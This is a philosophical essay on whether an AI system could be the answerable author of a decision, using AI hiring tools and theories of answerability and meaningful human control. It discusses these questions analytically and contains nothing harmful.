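# Could an AI System Be the Answerable Author of a Decision?

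## The question and the ideas it rests on

A party is answerable for a decision if others can sensibly ask it to justify that decision. A judge is answerable for a sentence, and a company is answerable for turning away an applicant. Computers have shaped such decisions for decades, but people have answered for them. As AI systems take over more of this decision-making, some philosophers have begun to ask whether a sufficiently capable system could be the *author* of a decision. The author in this sense is the party whose own judgment settled the matter and who must therefore answer for it, even if someone or something else wrote the text.

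Hiring illustrates the difficulty. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a firm that trains an AI system on its own past hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". The system returns a ranked shortlist from each pool, and a recruiter reviews the ranking and decides whom to advance. She can overrule it whenever she likes, and if an applicant complains, the firm can say exactly who signed off.

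Many people contributed to the decision. The recruiter approved the list, the firm bought the tool, a vendor configured it, and managers over many years made the hires that fill the training data. It is much harder to find anyone who asked what the firm should value in a new colleague. Somebody had to turn "good hire" into a quantity that a model could predict, and the choice matters because measuring productivity would favour different applicants from measuring length of stay. Walton, an independent researcher whose company builds AI systems for small businesses, uses the term *evaluative frame* for the aims and standards that a decision depends on. In his account, the recruiter inherited her frame. She took the ranking as evidence about merit, when it already contained a view of merit that she had never examined. The firm might reply that buying a tool with a stated target was a judgment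 about merit, and whether that reply succeeds depends on how much authorship requires.

The case is close to ordinary practice. A recruitment executive quoted in Global News' *Employers, job seekers increasingly using AI in the hiring process* said employers use AI "to help them rank, to help them sort, to help them summarize". Some vendors also look for traits that correlate with success in a role. *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here's How* (Sparks, 2026) cites a benchmarking report in which nearly a third of recruiters across industries used the technology. Of 270 recruiters for American school districts, 53% used it. Yet only 2% of more than 700 job-seekers in a connected survey said they had applied in the past year to a district that uses AI in hiring, which suggests that many applicants do not know there is a ranking to ask about. The recruiter may not be able to tell them much either.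 Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (2026) and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it reached them.

American courts already face a version of the problem. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from the firm Workday, and every one rejected him. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let his class action against Workday proceed, as Montgomery (2026) recounts in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that the tools used gaps in work history as a stand-in for disability. Workday says its software evaluates qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

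### A system that sets its own criterion

In Walton's imagined firm, a person makes the final decision. Suppose a later firm leaves that decision to an AI system. The firm tells the system only to staff a department, and the system works out for itself what makes a good candidate. It might prefer people who make their colleagues better at the job over people with the highest output of their own, and it records its reasons for that preference. It reads the applications, conducts the interviews, and sends the offers and rejections without a recruiter signing anything.

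Rejected applicants can appeal to the system, and one points out that the criterion counts against anyone who has spent years working alone, including people kept at home by illness. The system replies to the objection, concludes that the applicant is right, changes the criterion and reopens the earlier rejections that the change affects.

In the recruiter's case, nobody seems to have judged what merit should mean. Here, the system has at least gone through the motions of judging it and of listening to an objection. The question is whether the system could be the party that answers to the applicant, or whether it only produces the sentences that such a party would produce, while the answering still falls to somebody at the firm, or to nobody. The description above uses verbs such as "concludes" and "replies". A sceptic will say that these are true of the system only in the sense that a chess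 program "wants" to castle, and the sceptic may be right. The verbs describe what an observer would see and leave open what is behind it.

Products on sale in 2026 do parts of this job. In a press release, the recruiting-software company Workable (2026) describes an agent that scores every applicant against an "Ideal Candidate Profile" on fourteen dimensions and gives reasoning that a recruiter can review. When evidence is missing, the agent opens a chat to question the candidate and then re-scores them, all before a human looks at the file. The company says it has processed more than 120,000 candidates. The agent still produces a shortlist for a recruiter, and the company does not claim in the release that the agent can rewrite the profile or hear an appeal.

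In late 2026, AI agents do best on long tasks whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people need for the same work. Its original plot showed that length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR also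 found that people remain in charge of AI research at Anthropic, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Deciding what makes a good colleague is also hard to check, since no automatic test can show that a firm has picked the right conception of merit.

### The vocabulary of responsibility

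"Who is responsible for this rejection?" is ambiguous, and may only be a question about what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but whether they are to blame is a separate question. The ranking tool helps to cause rejections in this purely causal sense, as would a spreadsheet with a wrong formula.

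Moral responsibility requires more, and a common way of dividing it comes from David Shoemaker, who argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that everyday practice contains three distinct conceptions. Smith (2012), in a reply that shares Shoemaker's title, rejects the division and defends a single unified account. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, frames the distinctions as questions about whose decision it was, who is in a position to justify it, and who is to blame. They are useful despite the dispute because, in machine-aided decisions, the answer to each question is often a different party.

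*Attributability* concerns whose decision it was. In a weak sense, a decision is attributable to anyone others can trace it to, so the rejection is the recruiter's because her name is on it. In a stronger sense, it is attributable to the person whose character or values it expresses, as a lenient sentence expresses a judge's leniency. Zeiser imagines a recruiter, Susan, who cares about diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. When Susan reads the applications herself, her choice expresses these attitudes. When she follows a tool without understanding which qualities it rewarded, values she never endorsed have shaped the result, and the decision is to that extent less hers, even though she made it.

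*Answerability* concerns justification. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an answerable party as one liable to a demand for reasons, which does not yet make it blameworthy. Blame becomes possible only when the party can neither justify nor excuse what it did. The rejected applicant can sensibly ask the recruiter why she turned him down, and she can tell him that he ranked low. If he then asks why that ranking is a fair measure of merit, she may have no answer, and he could not put the question to the tool in the first firm.

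*Accountability* concerns the blame, sanction or duty to put things right that may follow a decision. Somebody must impose these consequences, and writers on public administration call that body a *forum*, meaning a court, a regulator, a parliament or anyone else with the right to demand an account. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) divides the relation into three steps: the forum can ask for information about what the party did, discuss it with the party, and impose a sanction. Kun thinks that too much of today's AI fails at every step. In the hiring case, the applicant might take the firm to a tribunal, and the firm might pay damages or dismiss the recruiter. Someone can be held accountable for a decision they did not make, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee. Someone can also be held accountable for a decision they cannot explain. A recruiter who relied on an opaque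 tool may be to blame for carelessness precisely because she has no explanation to give.

A *moral agent* is something that can do right or wrong and that others can hold responsible for it. The recruiter is one. In the AI industry, however, "agent" means software that pursues open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention. *No One to Blame* (2026) contrasts such software with older systems that worked as passive tools on strictly defined tasks. The system in the second firm is an agent in the industry's sense, but acting on its own does not make it a moral agent, just as it does not make a guard dog one.

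Philosophers often approach moral agency through the emotions people direct at one another. In 1962 P. F. Strawson gave the name *reactive attitudes* to resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the good or ill will others show us. If someone treads on your hand, the pain is the same whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but resentment is fitting only if they did it out of contempt. An applicant might resent the recruiter if he learned that she had approved the list without scrutiny or concern for whom it hurt. He might also swear at the ranking software, but that seems closer to kicking a vending machine in frustration than to resentment.

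Resentment can be out of place in two ways. An *excuse* covers a single act. If a clerk swapped two applicants' files and the recruiter could not have known, the recruiter has an excuse for that rejection but remains answerable for the next one. An *exemption* puts someone or something beyond blame altogether. On the usual view, small children are exempt because nobody can reasonably demand better of them. Strawson observed that people take an "objective" attitude towards the exempt and see them as something to manage, treat or train. Engineers take this attitude towards the ranking tool when they retrain it after it goes wrong. A large part of the question is whether the system in the second firm would be exempt too. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) ask whether AI systems belong with toddlers and non-human animals in this respect. They argue that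 some do not, at least where attributability is concerned, but they do not claim that such systems owe anyone a justification.

If the system is exempt, a *responsibility gap* may open, in which a machine causes a harm for which no one seems to be fairly responsible. Altehenger and colleagues describe a system so autonomous that neither its designers nor its users control or foresee its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. If the system cannot be responsible either, nobody is. Suppose that the system in the second firm adopts an unfair criterion that no one at the firm or the vendor could have predicted. On this reasoning, the applicant has a grievance but no one to hold it against. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. The recruiter's case differs in any event, because plenty of people there are traceable, but none of them seems to have exercised judgment.

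### Three separate questions

Public argument about AI tends to go straight to whether the machines are conscious. That question bears most directly on whether an AI system is a *moral patient*, something that others can wrong. The rejected applicant is a moral patient, and so is the recruiter, whom the firm could wrong by making her a scapegoat. Walton says there is no strong evidence that current AI systems are conscious, and no decisive argument that later ones cannot be. If the system in the second firm turned out to have experiences and interests, the firm might wrong it by deleting it or working it without limit.

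Whether a system can answer for what it does is a separate question from whether it is a moral patient. A newborn baby is a moral patient but cannot give reasons for what it does. Likewise, discovering that a machine can suffer would not show that it can justify a hiring criterion. The two questions may still be connected, but that would need a separate argument. Some philosophers hold that nothing can answer for its conduct unless it is vulnerable to the feelings of those it affects. If they are right, a machine without an inner life could never be answerable, however well it argued.

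The people who use a system need not become less responsible when the system takes on some responsibility, because responsibility in ordinary institutions is not a fixed quantity. A director who appoints a capable deputy does not make the deputy's decisions, but she answers for the appointment and for keeping the deputy in post after complaints. Walton similarly claims that even if a system could one day justify its own conduct, the recruiter would still have to justify hers. The applicant in the second firm could therefore have two complaints. He might ask the system why it chose that criterion and the firm why it let a machine choose, and a good answer to one question would not settle the other.

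## What it takes to be answerable for a decision

Angela Smith thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* she defends what she calls the rational relations view, on which a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments. These judgments are the person's views about what counts in favour of what, such as the view that a gap in a CV is a reason for doubt. Others can sensibly ask the person to defend a decision only if it reflects such a judgment, so Smith concludes that people are not responsible for decisions that reflect none.

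Height is one of her examples. "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation, and the answer will be about causes, such as genes. It makes no sense to ask what considerations persuaded someone to be short. "Why did you reject me?" could be a request for causes or for a defence. When the recruiter in the first firm tells an applicant that he ranked low, she explains his rejection without defending it. A machine can supply such explanations as long as someone can trace the causes. It is much less clear whether a machine could also be the right party to ask for a defence.

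According to Smith, a person can be answerable even if she did not reflect on her reasons when she acted and does not remember them afterwards, provided that she had them and can reasonably be expected to defend them. On this view, people are responsible for most of their beliefs and emotions, for what they notice, and for many things they unintentionally fail to do. In an example close to the hiring case, someone who sincerely holds egalitarian views still finds herself treating a person's race as a reason not to hire them. Smith thinks that others can reasonably ask her to defend that reaction, because the beliefs people avow do not settle what they treat as a reason. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that the reasoning follows later. Smith replies that a quick intuition can itself embody an evaluation, though she grants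 that no experiment has yet settled whether it does.

Because Smith does not require conscious reflection, a sceptic cannot exclude an AI system merely because nothing in it consciously weighed the applicants. But something else must then distinguish a judgment from a mere disposition to sort things, which a coin-sorting machine also has. Smith does not need to explain the difference, because she is writing about people, who plainly make judgments.

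Answerability in her sense does not require that anyone can demand an answer. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith also applies the same test to non-moral conduct, where the fitting responses may be aesthetic or intellectual. If a hiring criterion is mistaken about merit, its author would have to answer for it even if it is not morally wrong.

### Shoemaker's objection

David Shoemaker objects that theories like hers conflate attributability and answerability. He argues that people are also responsible for things that reflect no judgment, though he does not dispute that answerability requires evaluative judgments.

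Shoemaker offers two cases. In the first, a man fears spiders while sincerely believing that they are harmless. He might try to defend the fear or the belief, but he can hardly defend the conflict between them, since nobody thinks it worthwhile to hold conflicting attitudes. Yet people do hold one another responsible for being irrational. In the second, the mother of a serial killer considers her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify her care, because it does not rest on reasons. It still shows what she is like, and others may judge her character by it. He says that her care is attributable to her, although she is not answerable for it.

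Smith replies to the spider case that the man's irrationality is not a further thing he could be responsible for. If a woman is responsible for her contempt for people of other races and for refusing to hire them, it would be strange to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. Likewise, the man is responsible for his fear and for his belief. Calling him irrational means telling him to think again, because the judgments behind the two cannot both be right.

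Smith doubts that the mother has no reasons for her devotion. A woman who gave the same child up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel it. This suggests that the mother's care responds to the history she shares with her son, which she might well mention if asked. Smith admits that she cannot prove that every attachment rests on a judgment, and she does not expect examples to settle the matter.

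Smith has more confidence in another argument. If people were responsible for any feature of their psychology that explains their conduct, then people with obsessive-compulsive disorder would be responsible for the disorder, which explains much of what they do. Few of us believe that. Someone who calls Joe a disloyal friend for not visiting the hospital will take it back on learning that Joe has severe OCD. The argument is good, but it also causes some trouble for Smith's own view, because a fear of contamination looks like a judgment that certain things are dangerous. She acknowledges the problem and suggests that in genuine disorders the link between judgment and attitude fails.

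The two also disagree about accountability. Shoemaker imagines a husband, George, who misses his wife's hints every year and buys her the carnations she dislikes. He then imagines a George who has had several affairs and whose wife swings a golf club at him. He thinks the careless George is merely answerable, while the unfaithful George is accountable. Smith thinks the only difference is how badly each has behaved. If the wife finally lost her temper about the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so it would be odd for him to acquire a new kind of responsibility.

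If Shoemaker is right, an AI system might have something like a character, which its decisions expressed and which people could admire or dislike, even though it made no sense to ask the system to justify anything. Smith's view rules out this intermediate position. But neither of them offers a way of being answerable without evaluative judgments, so a defender of machine answerability has to meet that requirement on either view. Writers also use the word in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Derk Pereboom uses "answerability" for a form of responsibility that even sceptics about responsibility might accept.

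### Answerable without an answer

The recruiter in the first firm could not say why the ranking was a fair measure of merit. Shoemaker holds that a demand for justification makes sense only if its target can give a reason-based account, so by that standard she might not seem answerable. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, argues that this requirement is too strict. Suppose a petty thief is asked why he stole and says, "I just felt like it." He has no justification, even by his own standards, but he accepts that the question applies to him, unlike a person who took the thing because she believed it was hers. Hubbs takes this point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that "Why?" can be an appropriate question even when it has no answer.

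People ask "Why?" for more than one purpose. If they only want information, it is pointless to ask someone who has none. But they may also want the person to defend what she did or disavow it, and the thief can disavow the theft by admitting that it was unjustified. Similarly, the killer's mother can say that she ought not to care for her son, even though she will go on caring. For Hubbs this is enough to make her answerable, even though she cannot change how she feels. Anyone who insists that she must be able to change it assumes that responsibility is a matter of control, which Smith denies.

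The recruiter is in a similar position. She approved the list, so she has to defend it or disavow it. She might protest that she did not know what the tool was rewarding. Anscombe describes a similar case, in which a man pumps water into a house without knowing that somebody has poisoned the supply. Nobody can sensibly ask him to justify pumping poison, because he did not know he was doing that, but they may ask him to justify his ignorance. Likewise, if the recruiter did not know that the ranking penalised career breaks, the applicant can instead ask why she never found out.

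Hubbs does not extend answerability to everything that behaves badly. An owner can scold and train a puppy that has destroyed a couch, but cannot sensibly ask it to justify itself. His example of sneezing is more useful for thinking about machines. Sneezing wards off pathogens, but that benefit does not *justify* a sneeze, because nobody's idea of the benefit guided it. For a justification, the agent's own view of something as good must have guided its action. It is just as easy to find a purpose that a program serves, but finding one does not show that there is anything to ask for a justification.

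### Fitness to answer

Smith and Hubbs mostly consider the link between a person and what she did. Antony Duff, writing about criminal responsibility in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, also considers the condition of the person who has to reply. His model is the trial, where a defendant must be fit to plead. She must be able to understand that she is charged with wrongdoing and that a conviction would condemn her, and she must have some idea of what would count as an answer. Duff thinks the law has to address citizens with moral reasons as well as threats. Someone who understood only the threats could be deterred from crime but could not take part in a trial as he conceives of it.

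The capacities must be present at two times. A person must be able to recognise the reasons against the crime and guide herself by them when she acts, and she must be able to respond to the charge when she comes to court. If she was responsible for the crime but is now unfit for trial, a court cannot justly convict her. In a 2019 chapter, *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, Duff argues that answerability works in a similar way outside the courts, and that those who call someone to answer must be ready to listen. So a firm that had decided in advance to ignore its AI system's defence, however good, would seem not to be holding the system answerable.

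Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, denies that moral responsibility consists in answerability. He argues that people are responsible for good deeds as well as bad ones, but it is rarely appropriate to call on someone to answer for doing the right thing. A person who destroys a habitat does wrong, yet it is not obvious that he owed it to anyone else to leave it alone. We also say that someone is answerable *to* another person, but not that she is "blameworthy to" them. Zimmerman concludes that the theory reverses the order of explanation. If a wrongdoer owes others an answer, this is at least partly because she is already an agent who can deserve blame.

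Zimmerman also describes a woman who commits a murder on Monday and falls into a coma on Tuesday. If she had fallen into the coma immediately, nobody could have reproached her in time, but she would still have been responsible for the murder. Zimmerman uses this case against a related theory, that being responsible means being an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment. The case conflicts with Duff's view less than it seems to, because Duff agrees that a defendant who is now unfit for trial may have been responsible for the crime. He only rules out convicting her now.

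The objection leaves room for answerability to matter, but suggests that it may be neither the whole of responsibility nor its most basic part. It also means that more would have to be shown before an AI system could count as answerable. If owing an answer requires being able to deserve blame, an AI system could answer every question put to it and still owe nobody an answer. Whether blame makes sense without feeling is a large dispute that needs its own discussion.

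### Four conditions, and one hiring system

These arguments yield four conditions for being answerable for a decision:

1. The party makes evaluative judgments, which is to say that it takes some considerations to count for or against a choice. Smith, Shoemaker and Hubbs all require this.
2. The decision depends on those judgments. This is Smith's rational connection, and Shoemaker accepts it as a condition of answerability. Duff requires the related capacity to recognise reasons and be guided by them.
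3. The party can understand a demand for justification when others make it. Duff requires this of defendants. Shoemaker is committed to it as well, since he regards the demand as a form of communication that its target must be able to engage with. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, makes the same point about moral demands in general.
4. The party can revise its judgment in response, or at least disavow it. Smith describes the demand as a call to defend or disavow, and treats a charge of irrationality as a call to reconsider. Hubbs settles for an admission that the thing was unjustified. Shoemaker asks for something different, the ability to give reasons in the first place.

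Zimmerman could accept the list as an account of who can exchange reasons, but not of who is responsible.

The second firm's hiring system prefers people who make their colleagues better at the job, and this preference has the form of an evaluative judgment. Smith would need to know whether the system treats helpfulness as a reason or only produces sentences praising it. For her, a lack of conscious reflection would not settle the question. Hubbs would need to know whether the system chooses these people because it views helpfulness as good, or because training gave it habits that happen to benefit the firm, much as evolution gave people the sneeze reflex.

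The system also keeps a record of its reasons, but the record alone cannot show that the decision depended on them. The system might have picked candidates on some other basis and written the reasons afterwards. It would help to know whether the decision changes when only an application's evidence of helpfulness changes, and whether the system would abandon the criterion if helpful people turned out to be bad for the department.

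In response to the appeal on behalf of people who have worked alone, the system does not just repeat the applicant's score, so it has at least distinguished an objection from a request for information. It may be able to say that it had not foreseen this effect, as the man at the pump could say of the poison, and the applicant could then ask why it had not checked. Duff would also ask whether the system understands the objection as a complaint of *unfairness* and whether it has any idea what an adequate reply would be. Its treatment of bad objections would help answer this, because a system that gave way to everyone who complained would not have shown that it understood any complaint.

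Duff's requirement that the capacities be present at both times raises a practical difficulty, because the firm may have replaced the underlying model between the rejection and the appeal. The new model might understand the complaint perfectly but still be in the position of a new manager explaining a predecessor's decision from the files. For the appeal to count as the author answering, someone would first have to explain what makes the system handling the appeal the same one that issued the rejection.

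The system revises more than Hubbs requires of anyone, since it changes its criterion, whereas the thief only has to admit that he was wrong. Smith would still need to know that the system had reconsidered the judgment and not just stopped stating it. If it went on marking down solitary workers in the next round, its concession would have been empty. Shoemaker would ask whether it could give reasons for the new criterion as well as express regret for the old one.

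So the system as described does everything an observer could expect of an answerable party, but under each theory we would still need to know a further fact about what produced that behaviour. Experiments could investigate some of these facts. The hardest to establish is whether the system has judgments at all, and the philosophers disagree about both what would count as evidence and what the evidence shows.

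### Machines designed to answer

Some recent writers think machines can already be answerable in some form. Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, imagines a robot that moderates a discussion in a care home and discloses personal information about a resident, Tom. Tom may demand an explanation because his interests have suffered, and Kropf sees no reason why Tom should not demand it from the robot. On Kropf's account, a machine is answerable insofar as people are justified in demanding an explanation from it. He does not think care robots are accountable, because they feel no remorse and cannot meaningfully accept a sanction.

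Kropf starts from Smith's account but openly departs from it. He accepts that a robot's action does not reflect a judgment about reasons in her sense. He appeals instead to "functional equivalents of reasons", the programmed and learned structures that lead the robot to do one thing rather than another and that it can report. He is stricter about sincerity, which he considers part of a good answer. A present-day robot cannot stand behind what it says, and can be sincere only in the minimal sense that its output reliably matches its internal processes.

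Kropf's proposal concerns the same demand for reasons as Smith's, but sets much weaker conditions on who can receive it. Its weak point is the step from saying that Tom has a right to an explanation to saying that the robot should give it. If a lift traps Tom between floors, he also has a right to an explanation, and he should get it from whoever runs the building. Kropf replies that passing every question to the designers would ignore what the robot itself contributed. That reply would be stronger for the hiring system, which works out its own standard, than for a care robot, because, as Kropf himself says, today's robots follow guidelines that people supply and cannot develop their own moral standards.

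In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) worries instead that people lose touch with the world around them when their devices behave in ways they cannot understand. He proposes designing devices with "technological answerability", the capacity to recognise a human demand for an answer and respond to it. A music app asked why it played a new song might say that the listener had enjoyed similar music, or that a record label had paid for the placement. An elderly person's robotic assistant might explain that it dimmed the lights because she sleeps better that way. Tigard thinks full technical explanations are unnecessary and often unwelcome.

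Tigard says this is only an analogue of human answerability, which he ties to distinctly human capacities. The answer about the record label shows why the difference matters. It is informative, but it only gives a cause, like the answer to "Why are you so short?" The remark about sleep comes closer to a justification because it mentions something good about dim lights. But it would be a justification only if the assistant had been guided by its own view that her sleep was worth protecting, and Tigard does not suppose that devices need reasons of that human kind.

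He also quotes a test from Shoemaker's later work, under which an agent is answerable if it could in principle cite its "instead of" reasons, meaning its reasons for doing one thing rather than another. The hiring system at least offers reasons of this form when it explains why it prefers helpful colleagues to those with the highest individual output, but the first firm's ranking tool does not. The vendor could add Tigard's feature to the tool, and a rejected applicant would then learn that a two-year gap had lowered his score. But he would have to go to someone other than the tool to object that he had spent those years caring for his father.

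## What it takes for a decision to have an author

A decision can lack an author even when the person who handles it is able to author it. The recruiter in the first firm can weigh considerations, understand a complaint and change her mind, which are the capacities that theories of answerability require. Yet nobody seems to have judged what merit should mean before the rejections went out.

Walton explains this by separating two kinds of requirement. A requirement on the *author* concerns what kind of thing the author must be, such as a human being or something conscious. A requirement on the *authorship* concerns what somebody must have done, whoever that was. For example, a court could require that only sworn translators handle its documents, or that someone compare each translation with the original. If a sworn translator signed a translation without opening the original, the first requirement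 would be met but the second would not. Walton thinks the recruiter's firm is in a similar position, because plenty of people there could have judged what merit means but none of them did.

He is an independent researcher, and his paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. He says his diagnosis also applies to the AI company he runs. He used several AI models to search the literature, draft sections and test his arguments, but says he originated the thesis, checked every citation and answers for the final text. On his view, a person can be the author of a decision even if a system supplied every word of it, and supplying the words does not by itself make the system the author. Copyright law has a separate notion of an author.

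### Five points of judgment

Walton defines authorship as the exercise of answerable judgment at five points in a decision that a machine helps to make. Someone settles the *ends* and the *standards* once, when setting up the system. *Verification*, *acceptance* and *final form* come up in every decision. He considers all five necessary, although he says that authorship comes in degrees. As an example of success, he describes a physician who uses an AI system to draft a consultation note. The system extracts medication changes, organizes the patient's history and proposes a summary. She reads the draft, corrects it and signs.

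The ends are what the decision is for. The physician wants an accurate record that serves the patient's care, and she would not trade that for seeing more patients in a day. The first firm's tool also has an end, to predict "high performers", but it came with the product, and no one at the firm asked whether it was the right thing to want from a new colleague.

Standards determine what counts as a good output. The physician takes hers from her profession, which expects a note to be clinically accurate and complete. Because these standards exist independently of the tool, she can check any draft against them. The recruiter has no independent standard for judging a ranking. She has only the tool's own score, which is what she needs to check.

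Verification means checking an output against whatever it is supposed to describe. The physician was in the room, so she can compare the draft with what happened. The recruiter could open the applications at the bottom of the list, but without a standard she would not know what to look for. Walton thinks a good system weakens verification first. Each correct output is evidence that the next one will be correct, so skipping the check becomes more reasonable as the system improves, until it meets a case that its record does not cover. He compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle. A component had repeatedly worked outside its tested limits and come back intact, and people took each safe return as confirmation that they could exceed those limits again.

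A proposal becomes an act when someone accepts it. Nothing enters the patient's record until the physician signs, and no applicant hears from the firm until the recruiter approves the list. The two approvals may look the same to an observer, but the physician signs because the draft matches the consultation, while the recruiter approves because nothing made her stop. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes the same problem higher up an organisation. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. The analyst's doubts can disappear along the way without anyone making an obvious mistake, and the executive then commits the organisation without knowing about them.

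The last point, final form, is a willingness to stand behind what goes out, including foreseeable effects that nobody intended. The physician's note carries her name, and she will answer for it if it misleads a colleague. The rejections also carry the recruiter's name. Walton predicts that blame will run "downhill" to the recruiter because she is closest to the act and easiest to replace. If the firm dismisses her, the next recruiter will use the same definition of merit.

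Walton's physician is an easy case. She witnessed the events that the note describes, and her profession agrees fairly well on what a good note is. A physician with forty drafts to sign at the end of a shift might behave much like the recruiter. Walton replies that speed does not matter as long as the physician really checks and accepts each note. That seems right, but it means that an outsider cannot tell from the signatures alone which notes have an author.

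### Why readiness to defend is not enough

Suppose the recruiter is clever and well-meaning. When an applicant complains, she defends "high performer" well on the spot, listens to his objection and offers to think again. Walton still denies that she authored the decision. In his view, someone must at some time have faced the choice of what to value, recognised it as a choice and made it. He does not think the recruiter made that choice just because she is willing to defend what she was given.

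The theories of answerability require less than this. Smith allows that people are answerable for judgments they never consciously reflected on, and on Hubbs's account the recruiter must defend or disavow the list because she approved it. She can therefore be answerable for the rejection without being its author.

This difference matters even though the applicant hears the same words either way. Imagine another recruiter, who worked out the same defence with the head of the department before the firm chose any tool. If she had found the definition of merit unfair, she would have picked a different one, and different people would have got jobs. The improvised defence came too late to change anything. The difference matters even more for machines, because a language model can write a fluent defence of almost any criterion on request. If readiness to defend a decision were enough for authorship,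 such a model would qualify far too easily.

An obvious difficulty for Walton is that people mostly absorb their ideas of merit from parents, schools and employers, so a human recruiter may seem to inherit her values just as the tool inherits its own from old hiring records. He answers that authorship doesn't require inventing a standard. A person can adopt one by confronting the choice it contains and making it her own. The medical profession chose its standards, and it revises and defends them. The physician adopted them when she entered a practice that holds her to them, but she still has to judge whether they fit the patient in front of her.

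The firm bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit. Walton would not count the purchase as a judgment about merit, even if the vendor had thought hard about "high performer", because the vendor was choosing a target for a general product. Nobody decided that this target was the right measure for this firm and this job. The purchase could have been an adoption if a manager had learned that "high performer" meant a high rating from one's boss after a year, asked whether bosses give higher ratings to people like themselves, and then kept or changed the target for a reason she could state.

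The line between adopting and inheriting standards is less sharp than Walton makes it. A medical student may learn the rules of note-taking to pass an exam without ever thinking about the values behind them, and joining a hospital is not obviously more reflective than joining a firm that uses a ranking tool. But the physician, unlike the recruiter, belongs to a profession that chose the standards and can still explain that choice. So the note has authored standards mainly because of the profession's judgment, and only secondarily because of her own.

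Critics may also object that many institutional decisions have always failed Walton's test. He accepts this, since bureaucracies rubber-stamped decisions long before AI. He claims only that fluent AI systems make rubber-stamping easier to do and harder to notice.

### Control and ownership

Many writers on AI and responsibility would describe the recruiter's problem as a loss of control. The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that no one would be responsible if a machine chose the targets. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that putting a person nearby does not solve the problem, since the system may work too fast and on too large a scale for her to supervise. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore set out two conditions that any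 system must meet to be under meaningful control.

They call one of them *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts of the situation, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that could tell wolves from huskies only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring tool that picked out good employees by their unbroken work histories would fail in the same way.

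The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

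Walton argues that the recruiter's firm could satisfy both conditions, because the tool follows the firm's stated reasons and somebody understands it and can be blamed for it. A defender of the framework can reply that a tool that uses a biased definition of merit does not track the *relevant* moral reasons. Walton grants this, but points out that somebody must first decide which reasons are relevant, and neither condition covers that decision. He also describes software that sorts customer-support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Everyone accepts its definition of escalation and its operators understand it well, yet the person who works through the list may never have decided how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it. In that case, she is working within a sound frame that she did not author. A person can also author a bad frame, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven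 themselves say that a weapon is under meaningful control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack.

Walton is right about the conditions as they stand, but the framework also includes advice for designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell them to begin by identifying whose reasons matter, which reasons those are and how responsive the system must be to them. A firm that followed this advice would have to discuss what it wants from a colleague, and in doing so it might author its ends, even if it didn't call it that.

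The framework has a more basic limitation when the question is whether a machine could be an author. Its only explicit constraint on whose reasons a system should track is that they be those of human beings, so the definition leaves no room for a system's own reasons, however good. Control and authorship could even belong to different parties. Suppose the hiring system in the second firm responds well to the moral reasons of everyone concerned, and one manager understands what it can do and knows that people will blame her if it goes wrong. The system might then be under meaningful human control even though no human chose its criterion. The applicant would know whom to blame without knowing who had judged what counts as merit.

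In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) finds tracking too weak for a different reason. People who make art with AI often do not know at first what they want. Their reasons form as they work, and they revise or abandon some of them. Cao therefore asks whether a creator's reasons can change over time, whether she reflects on them, whether they change the work's course, and whether she can reject the system's default direction. Reasons can also form during hiring. A recruiter who reads forty applications may discover from the thirtieth that the job needs someone patient. She loses that chance if she sees only a ranking.

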